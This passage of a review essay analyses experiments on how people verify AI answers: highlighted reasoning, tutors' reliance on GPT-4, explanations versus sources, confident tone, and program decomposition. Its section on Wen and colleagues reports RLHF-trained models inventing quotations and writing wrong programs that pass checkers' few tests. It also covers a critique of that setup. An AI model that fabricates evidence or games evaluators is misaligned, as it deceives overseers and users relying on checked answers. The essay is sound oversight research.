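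The 63 participants were undergraduate and graduate students. Each judged ten responses, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes for each. They could not use scratch paper or outside help.

| Format | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False alarm | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% (± 28.26) | 72.21% (± 21.99) | 21.18% | 27.79% |
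| Highlighted | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% (± 20.28) | 54.83% (± 30.13) | 15.52% | 45.17% |

Highlighting saved students 15 seconds per answer, about a quarter of their time, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. Half the answers in the test were wrong, and students' overall accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7%. The paper lists better accuracy among its findings, but that holds only for right answers.

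The evidence is stronger for the loss on wrong answers than for the gain on right ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on wrong answers about 1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one on right answers more than a third of the time.

The scoring may exaggerate how much highlighting hurt error detection. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a rejection, reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in two minutes has little confidence in it. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and each timeout on a wrong answer counted as a catch. But timeouts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if nobody in the highlighted group timed out, students with plain text would have had to time out on nearly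 two in five wrong answers to account for the gap, and they averaged only 62 seconds.

### Where a number came from and how the model used it

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlighted evidence makes an answer look more trustworthy, even when its reasoning is flawed. They compare this to the way people trust misleading citations from search engines. They report students' decisions and times but no ratings of trust, so the explanation is an inference from the higher acceptance rate.

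The paper gives four examples of wrong answers that students accepted with highlights:

- **A missing step.** A music festival costs ¥420. Arash has ¥90, and a youth club will pay a fifth, which is ¥84. The model subtracts only the ¥90 and says he is ¥330 short. The right answer is ¥246.
- **Bad arithmetic.** Fog takes 241 minutes to cover 5 miles of a city that is 85 miles across. The model correctly finds 17 stretches of 5 miles, then multiplies 17 by 241 and gets 4,100 instead of 4,097.
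- **A missed fact.** A kicker scores field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model counts two. It did not highlight the third.
- **A misread question.** An uprising starts in three regions and spreads to three more. Asked how many regions it started in, the model answers six.

None of these mistakes is about where a fact came from. A student who traces the ¥420 and the ¥90 back to the question will find both there, but must still notice that the model never subtracted the club's share. In the football example, the colours may have done harm, because a reader who looks mainly at coloured phrases will skip the one that matters. The project page says that readers can scan a highlighted response almost instantly to see where the answer came from. That is probably why checking was faster, but it doesn't show whether the model used the facts correctly, which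 is harder to check. Nguyen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and don't say how often each type occurred, or whether students with plain text accepted the same answers.

The overall figures suggest that highlights made students less demanding without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Students with plain text rejected 21.18% of right answers and 72.21% of wrong ones. Highlighting cut the first figure by 5.66 points, or 27%, and the second by 17.38 points, or 24%. It seems to have turned about one rejection in four into an acceptance, whether the answer was right or wrong. A student who sees matching colours and skips the rest of the check would behave this way and would also finish sooner. The two percentages may be close partly by chance, given how uncertain the gain on right answers is.

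Rewriting the question can also hide changes to the original. In a passage about 1,003 Korean immigrants, Llama 3.1 70B changed "231 women and children" to 201 in its rewritten question and then used 201 in its solution. The original text may be wrong, since the passage also gives 802 men, and 201 fits the total. But a checker who sees only the rewritten version would find that the question and solution agree, and wouldn't know the model had changed a number.

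### When most answers are right

Nguyen and colleagues defend highlighting by arguing that models are right more often than they are wrong. They estimate students' overall accuracy on 17 sets of questions by weighting their accuracy on right and wrong model answers by how often the model is right on each set. On average, the estimate is 3.33 points higher with highlighting.

The same weighting shows where the advantage ends. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, highlighting gains 5.66 points on the right answers and loses 17.38 on the wrong ones, and the two cancel when

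5.66 × (1 − *p*) = 17.38 × *p*, which gives *p* = 5.66 / 23.04 ≈ 24.6%.

Highlighting therefore lowers overall accuracy once more than about one answer in four is wrong. This matches the paper's estimates for SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations on which all five models got more than a quarter wrong. Highlighting lowers estimated accuracy there by about 2 points on average. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the gain on right answers, and if that gain is really zero, highlighting never improves accuracy.

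Part of the 3.33 points also comes from the models making fewer mistakes when they wrote with tags, rather than from students' checking, because the estimates use a separate model accuracy for each format. On a set of algebra questions called AQUA, the estimates imply that Gemini 1.5 Flash was right about 81% of the time without tags and 96% with them, and the students' estimated accuracy rises by 5.8 points. If the model had been right 81% of the time in both formats, the students' estimated gain would have been only 1.3 points.

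The table applies the students' measured rates to piles of 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, highlighted | Accuracy of accepting everything | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% | 14 | 23 |
| 10% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% | 28 | 45 |
| 25% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 75% | 69 | 113 |
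| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% | 139 | 226 |

The defence has a serious weakness when few answers are wrong. At error rates of 5% and 10%, highlighting is more accurate than plain text, but accepting every answer unread is far more accurate than either. Highlighted checking is more accurate than both alternatives only when between about 22% and 25% of answers are wrong. Below that range, its advantage over plain text comes from moving people towards accepting everything, which defeats the purpose of having a checker.

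Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. With 10% of answers wrong, highlighting leads to 17 more false acceptances and 51 fewer false alarms per 1,000 answers than plain text, so it does more harm than good if a false acceptance is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. With 1% wrong, a false acceptance would have to be more than 32 times as bad. Highlighting also makes accepted answers less reliable. With 10% wrong, 5.6% of the answers people accept with highlights are wrong, compared with 3.8% with plain text.

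Highlighting also saves about four hours of checking over those 1,000 answers, but people miss roughly one more error for every 15 minutes saved. That is probably a bad tradeoff for medical or legal work, where Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlighting could give a false sense of reliability.

### Tutors, online workers and wrong advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested highlighting and written reasoning separately. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, for example by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone judged 20 cases in each of five arrangements, in varying order: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasoning, the verdict with highlighted phrases, and the verdict with both. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases. Participants had no time limit.

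The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong judgments on the cases that the AI got wrong:

| What people saw | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |

People got about half of these cases wrong even without the AI, so the cases were hard or debatable, and only the rise above that baseline reflects the AI's influence. Written reasoning raised over-reliance significantly but highlighting did not, which seems to conflict with the result for highlighted chains of thought. The students in that experiment always had reasoning to read, so the closest match is the comparison between reasoning alone and reasoning with highlights. When highlights were added to reasoning, over-reliance fell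 by 3 points among tutors and rose by 4 among online workers. Neither change is large for a measure based on four cases per person.

The highlights also served different purposes. In the tutoring study, they marked phrases that GPT-4 classified as good praise, so a reader could agree or disagree with each one. They didn't link a line of reasoning to its source. People were also slower with highlights, taking 11 to 13 seconds per case compared with 6 to 7 with the verdict alone.

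Online workers followed the AI's advice more often than tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. Because most of the advice was right, online workers were more accurate, at 74.7% compared with 71.2% for tutors, averaged over all five arrangements. Adding written reasoning to the verdict involves the same tradeoff. It cut tutors' errors by 5 points where the AI was right and added 9 where it was wrong, so it would stop helping them if the AI were wrong more than about 36% of the time. For online workers, the threshold is about 31%. Neither group was as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

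This study provides only indirect evidence about false acceptance. In three of the four cases the AI got wrong, it called good praise bad, so following it meant rejecting good praise. Only one case per arrangement tested whether people would approve bad praise.

### Explanations and sources

Two other experiments suggest that explanations do less harm when people can easily check them against a source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Each person had the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or a model's explanation of why the extracted fact was right. The passages and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full article, but people with explanations caught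 fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every extracted fact, including the wrong ones, but it sometimes refused and explained why a fact was wrong.

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could click to open two evidence passages. They considered the evidence most important whether or not they also had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of these participants opened both passages for every claim and that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Some participants used the passages to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

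A reader can check a source to find out whether a kicker scored two field goals or three, but not whether the model should have subtracted the youth club's ¥84. In the second case, every number is already in the question, and the student still has to work out what to do with them.

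## Programs and reading answers judged in minutes

A grade-school math problem takes seconds to read, but checking a program or an answer about a long text takes minutes, and checkers often can't finish reading in time. Two 2024 studies, which share their first two authors, tested people on such material. In the September study, researchers trained models to win approval and measured how often people then accepted wrong answers. In the June study, they had a model divide faulty programs into parts and measured how well people repaired them. The models in both studies are long outdated.

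### A model trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to adapt chat models to what people want. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, a model can earn more reward by making its answers look right more often.

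In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and a question with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, a set with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The researchers trained the reading model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. One used a reward model that predicted people's judgments of answers to reading questions, and the other used a reward model that predicted which of two replies people preferred on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated human checking with tests. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so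 the programming model was rewarded whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This simulated check agreed with people's judgments (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover.

### Who checked the answers, and for what pay

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions. The model had written some of the answers before training and others after, but the judges didn't know which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

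The researchers started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programs. After a practice round, they dropped people who did badly, blindly agreed with the model, cheated or worked carelessly. A less carefully selected group might have accepted more wrong answers.

Reading checkers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay depended on how confident people said they were:

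| Stated confidence | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

These rules rewarded people for overstating their confidence. Someone who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting doubt. Claiming full confidence paid best even for someone who was only 50% sure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" replies, which they counted as rejections, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as true probabilities. The rules were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the changes on their own.

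### More wrong answers accepted

Training raised the share of answers that people accepted but hardly raised the share that were correct. The increases in false acceptance given in the abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rise in share of all answers accepted |
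|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of reading answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 41.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 59.2% | 51.8% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 14.3 points |

The false-acceptance columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, probably about 100 per task. The other columns give estimated rates over all questions.

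The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but the other figures allow an estimate. Each additional false acceptance adds one acceptance and one checking error. Each additional false alarm also adds an error but removes an acceptance. If the model is right as often as before, then for every 100 answers

change in wrong answers accepted = (change in errors + change in acceptances) / 2

change in right answers rejected = (change in errors − change in acceptances) / 2.

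For programs, errors rose by 14.4 points and acceptances by 14.3, so people accepted about 14 more wrong programs and rejected about as many right ones as before. For reading answers from the model trained on judgments of reading answers, errors rose by 15.6 and acceptances by 6.0, which implies that people accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected 5 more right ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, people accepted about 8 more wrong answers and rejected 1 fewer right one. These estimates assume that the model's correctness did not change, and each point of actual change would shift them by half a point.

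Highlighting key facts apparently made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. After approval training, people got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the first reading setup they did worse than chance.

Errors increased for most checkers in every setup, with 71% and 76% affected in the two reading setups and 90% among those who judged programs. A test on each person's change gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading setups and 0.049 for programs. The result for programs is less certain because it comes from only ten people and its p-value is just under the usual threshold.

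People also didn't try less hard after training. Program checkers spent an average of 558 seconds per program, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. Reading checkers used the full three minutes both times. At 240 words a minute, someone could read only about a fifth of the passage in that time, even if they skipped the question and the model's argument. Most checkers therefore had to choose which parts of the passage to read, and the argument was an obvious guide. Wen and colleagues used only one time limit per task, so they didn't test whether more time would have closed the gap.

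To test whether the reward caused the problem, the researchers also trained models on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. These models did answer correctly more often, and false acceptance rose much less. On reading questions, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and many checkers chose "unsure". In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, training only for right answers made solutions harder to judge. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and OpenAI's solutions had also grown much longer.

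### How the errors became harder to see

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more believable. One question was about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The original model gave a vague argument that publishers would have more money. The trained model chose the same wrong answer but supported it with invented quotations about economic gains of billions a year. A checker agreed, citing the statistics. Checkers could search the passage for each quotation, but that takes time, and selectively chosen real quotations can also make a wrong answer seem supported.

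The model also contradicted itself more before training. In one case, it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which a checker could notice without reading the passage. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, which made them easier to follow but removed a clue that the answer was wrong.

Checkers usually wrote three to five tests. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed all the checker's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's version passed 58.3% of the full set, but the checker caught it.

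In another problem, people line up to buy 25-ruble cinema tickets, each with a single 25, 50 or 100-ruble note, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. The natural method is to keep count of the notes received. The original model's program looked back at the previous one or two customers without checking that they existed, and people easily spotted this mistake. The trained model's program kept a count and checked its position in the line before looking back two places. It was still wrong, but it passed all five of the checker's tests.

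After training, the model's wrong programs also had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, named pieces of code that each do one job, like the marked steps of a math solution. Checkers who couldn't follow this code relied more on running tests, which were similar to the ones the model had learned to pass. In one example, the original model had put a condition in a separate function called `check`, where people found the mistake, while the trained model had spread the same job over nested loops and conditions.

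### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup was flawed. They found that the code cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. As a result, training did little to reward correct answers.

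Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward and the original code. As in the original, the reward rose while the share of right answers fell slightly. Each trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the share of right answers from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

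Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. The original pattern may therefore depend on the older model or its prompts, and they didn't separate the effects of the two.

The setup for programs had similar faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. The token limit may also explain the dense code, since extra functions use up tokens and a program that stops halfway usually fails its tests. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs, but they didn't retrain that model.

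Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They also said they never directly rewarded deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention these choices. They add that judges in the earlier work that inspired the design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

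The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary approval training makes models mislead people. Developers who give the model and the reward model enough information may instead get a model that is right more often. The critique weakens the measurements of people less, because thirty-five readers and ten programmers did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever the reason for the models' behaviour.

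Chandna and colleagues ran no tests with people, so nobody knows how often checkers would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. Even if they accepted 70% of them, as checkers did in the Chatbot Arena setup, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 from a model that is right 72% of the time, compared with 35 from one that is right half the time.

### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

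In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (June 2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to make programs easier to work on. GPT-4 wrote solutions to hard problems from APPS and a similar set, CodeContests. A model then divided the solutions into functions and described what each was for. People had to repair the programs that didn't work.

The researchers chose the divisions by how much they helped people. They defined the assistive value of a divided program as

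assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*Aₜ*) d*t*,

where *Aₜ* is the program after a person has worked on it for *t* minutes, eval is the share of tests it passes, and *T* is the length of the session. In an invented example, two versions of a program each pass 20% of the tests at the start of a 30-minute session. Someone fixes one version completely after 20 minutes, which gives it a value of 0.2 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 14. The other takes 5 minutes to fix, so its value is 0.2 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 26.

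To learn which ways of dividing a program were useful, the researchers sampled five versions of each program from several models. People repaired them and noted how the division had helped or hindered. The researchers then looked for pairs of versions with clearly different values, in which what people liked about one matched what they disliked about the other. They needed only five such pairs, which they put into GPT-4's prompts as examples. GPT-4 used them to criticise a first attempt at dividing a new program, revise it, and rank the results.

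They also ran the original and divided programs on the tests and rejected any division that changed the outputs. If eight retries failed, people got the undivided program. The divided program therefore kept the original's faults, which makes this one of the few experiments to change a solution's structure while holding its errors nearly fixed. The text also changed, because the new functions came with names and descriptions.

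### What the splits did for novices and experts

Thirty programmers took part, for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six medalists from national or international informatics olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium-level problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 problems that GPT-4's original program had failed.

| Group | Fully repaired, undivided program | Fully repaired, learned split | Speed-up |
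|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |

Both groups gained about 33 percentage points, or 10 of the 30 problems. Non-experts with split programs did slightly better than experts without them. The time non-experts needed to get programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests fell from 40 minutes to 12. The differences in repairs and speed were statistically significant.

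The time limit is unclear. The instructions let people stop after 30 minutes, but the researchers report that non-experts spent at least 74 minutes repairing 30% of the undivided programs, and experts at least 68 minutes repairing 56.7%. Thirty minutes may have been when people could give up rather than a strict limit. Either way, these sessions were much longer than the ten minutes checkers had in the approval study.

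Splitting programs helped mostly on hard problems. It made little difference on problems that non-experts repaired in less than 25 minutes, but a large difference on those that took more than 40. If the researchers sorted problems by repair times on the undivided programs, chance may have exaggerated this contrast, because some problems took long only through bad luck and would have gone faster on a second try even without splitting. The pattern is still plausible, since a short program leaves little to search.

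Splitting a program into more functions did not necessarily help people repair it. One comparison method mechanically put every loop and if-statement into its own function. It produced the most functions, 4.5 per APPS program compared with 3.1 for the learned splits, and the simplest ones, but people repaired fewer programs with it. Good splits made the program's approach clear. In one case, the functions `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles` each handled a special case, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. In another, functions for toggling doors showed that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected one another.

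People were poor at predicting which splits would help. When Wen and colleagues asked them to choose the more useful of two versions without repairing either, they picked the one with the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples from real repairs, chose correctly 78.1% of the time.

Splitting a program after it was finished may also have avoided a loss of accuracy. When asked to write divided programs from the start, GPT-4 solved 16.7% of the APPS problems instead of 18.3%. The difference is only two problems out of 120, so it may be chance, but it fits the legibility tax that OpenAI reported.

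### Repairing a program and judging one

People in the repair experiment worked only on programs that were wrong, and the system scored each attempt on hidden tests. Unlike checkers, they could not falsely accept a program, because a failed test would expose the remaining fault. The gains therefore show that structure helps people find and fix faults, but not that it helps them decide whether a program has any.

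Wen and colleagues set a right-or-wrong task only for models. When GPT-4 judged its own programs, dividing them into parts raised its accuracy on APPS from 10.2% to 42.9%. On CodeContests, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 62.5%. These scores are strangely low, since GPT-4 had solved 18.3% of the APPS problems and a judge that accepted every program would have scored 18.3% on the full set. The scores probably cover mainly wrong programs, which would make them close to detection rates. The researchers give no false-alarm rate, so GPT-4 may have become better at finding faults or only more likely to reject any program, as apparently happened with other models when they read solutions with numbered steps.

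### Choosing structure by what people achieve

GPT-4's undivided APPS programs averaged 0.4 functions and the learned splits averaged 3.1, while approval training in the other study removed helper functions from wrong programs. People with divided programs could often find a fault by reading, while those with dense programs depended on tests that the model was good at passing. The comparison is indirect, because the models and tasks differed and the reward in the programming task came from simple tests rather than people's opinions of the code.

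How the researchers measured success probably mattered more than whether people were involved. A split earned a high value only if somebody repaired the program sooner and hidden tests confirmed the repair. In the approval study, a convincing wrong answer could earn as much reward as a right one. Preferences would not have been a good substitute for repair times, because people's first impressions of the splits were no better than guesses. Their opinions after repairing a program were more informative. They then rated the learned splits as more helpful than the alternatives, in line with their results.

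OpenAI's checkability training also rewarded solutions for convincing a judge, but its verifier kept learning from the latest convincing mistakes. The reward models in the approval study did not. This may explain why solutions stayed legible in OpenAI's training, while wrong answers became harder to catch in the approval study.

It is still unclear whether learned splits would help hurried people catch the wrong programs that approval training produced. Wen and colleagues say they did not test splitting on subtle errors that people tend to overlook. A function's description could reveal a missing case, as it did with the piles, but it could also mislead. Someone with ten minutes may read that a function "checks that the clerk has change" and assume that the code does so.

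## Confident tone and the acceptance of wrong reasoning

Approval training made models argue more persuasively for wrong answers, but it changed both the content and the wording of their arguments. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing whether style alone makes readers more willing to accept flawed reasoning. They varied how sure a model sounded or how much of its reasoning people saw. None of them tested people on math problems or compared people with and without a deadline.

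### Sure-sounding moral reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* found that omissions were harder to spot than contradictions. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture of an everyday situation with a short description, a chain of thought written by GPT-4, and a verdict on whether the action was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. The paper mentions no time limit.

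The verdict either matched the majority view of human judges or reversed it. The reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. These are the shares of people who reported an error:

| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

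When the verdict was right, about half or more of the readers missed each kind of flaw. The researchers conclude that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But some people may have reported an error because they disagreed with the verdict. When the verdict was wrong rather than right, reports of errors rose by 23 points for sound reasoning and by 17 to 27 points for flawed reasoning. Much of the apparent gain in detection may therefore not come from finding the flaw.

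The researchers also varied the tone by having GPT-4 add words such as "might" and "perhaps" to make a hedged version, and "definitely" or "it is evident that" to make a confident one. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average.

| Tone | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Agreement with right verdicts (1–7) | Agreement with wrong verdicts (1–7) |
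|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 5.11 | 2.52 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 5.16 | 2.42 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 4.97 | 2.46 |

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error by 7 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 10 when it was wrong. Hedged wording made almost no difference, so these results don't support the paper's conclusion that hedging leads to better-calibrated judgments. They also don't show that confidence "inflates reliance", as the paper concludes, because agreement and trust barely changed.

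The paper describes the error percentages for each tone as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but they must also include the sound reasoning. When the verdict was right, the three kinds of flaw average 46% in the first table, but the percentage for every tone is below 39%. Including the row for sound reasoning brings the first table's average to 35%, which matches the average of the three tones. Part of the fall in errors may therefore come from fewer false alarms on sound reasoning.

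Confident wording almost certainly reduced reports of errors in sound reasoning as well. Across the four rows, three for kinds of flaw and one for sound reasoning, reports of errors fell by an average of 10.3 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the four falls must add up to about 41 points. The appendix puts the largest fall for any kind of flaw at about 10 points, so the three kinds can account for at most 30, and reports of errors in sound reasoning must have fallen by at least 11. Confident wording seems to have made people less ready to report any error, real or not, much as highlighting made students more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

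The size of the effect is uncertain. If the 800 people were spread evenly over the tones, each percentage in the table comes from about 133 people. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 10-point one about 9% of the time and one as large as the 7-point one about 22% of the time. For the two gaps combined, the figure is about 4%. In the researchers' fuller statistical model, which allows for differences between scenarios, a confident tone and omissions were the strongest predictors of misplaced trust.

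The researchers counted trust as misplaced when someone missed a flaw and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7. This happened with 35% to 42% of the omissions, but with only 9% to 14% of the contradictions and invented details. The researchers acknowledge that readers may have found some missing steps too obvious to state, in which case reporting no error was reasonable.

Models sound confident more often than they hedge. In a sample of explanations from six models released in 2023 and 2024, 23% to 36% contained markers of certainty and 4% to 9% contained hedges. Newer models may differ.

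### A closing sentence about certainty

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied only a single sentence at the end of the model's reasoning, whereas the moral scenarios used confident words throughout the text. The study asked 68 people to judge a model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning was either correct or contained a planted flaw, and it ended with a statement that the model was very certain about its thinking, a statement that it was somewhat hesitant, or neither. Each person saw all six combinations, in varying order, and accepted or rejected each answer. The session took about 15 minutes, and the paper mentions no time limit on individual questions.

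| Condition | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

Trust differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the certain and uncertain versions and by about 0.3 between correct and flawed reasoning. The differences in acceptance come from few judgments. People made 136 judgments with each type of closing sentence, so the 12-point gap between the certain and uncertain versions amounts to about 16 judgments. The 8-point gap between correct and flawed reasoning also amounts to about 16, out of 204 for each.

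These acceptances are correct, at least in the example the paper prints. The model's answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is right in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, but then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion. If the other questions worked the same way, people were right to accept the answers, and the hesitant sentence raised the false alarm rate from 9% to 16%. The experiment would then show that hedging can lead people to reject right answers, but not that certainty leads them to accept wrong ones.

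Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when people pressed a button. Format had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because each person saw only one format, which left 22 or 23 people in each group. Acceptance was 89% with immediate reasoning, 95% with the delay and 88% with the button. The 7-point gap between the delay and the button has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 16 points, which is more than the gap between the certain and uncertain sentences.

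The true gap between two formats would have to be about 13 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers had calculated that 48 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That may be true when comparing each person's own answers, but comparing three separate groups would take roughly 120 people by the same standard calculation, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's answers. The study therefore can't show whether timing matters, and it didn't test whether steps are easier to check than prose.

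Several participants asked for separate steps so that they could see where wrong information came in, and others wanted a summary that they could expand. Participants repeatedly complained about reasoning that didn't match the answer, which made them more wary even when the answer seemed right. The paper states that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning did, but the study had no condition without reasoning for comparison.

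### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Neither of these experiments compared answers with and without explanations, so they don't show how much an explanation adds to the appeal of a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 308 people in August 2024. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They deleted the explanations to make the answer-only versions and added three real web links to make the versions with sources.

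Because the questions had two possible answers, giving the same answer as a wrong AI is a false acceptance.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

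The accuracy column averages the rates for right and wrong answers. When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. Much of the false acceptance therefore reflects mistaken beliefs people already had, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

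Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Without sources, acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points, another case in which accuracy improves while people catch fewer errors. Chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one for wrong answers about 15% of the time. With sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 points, which is much less likely to be chance.

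When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and reduced the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The drop in follow-up questions may be more serious for someone checking an answer, because people who feel satisfied with an answer stop looking for errors.

Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened at least one link and 24% of the time if they opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

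### Contradictions that people could have used

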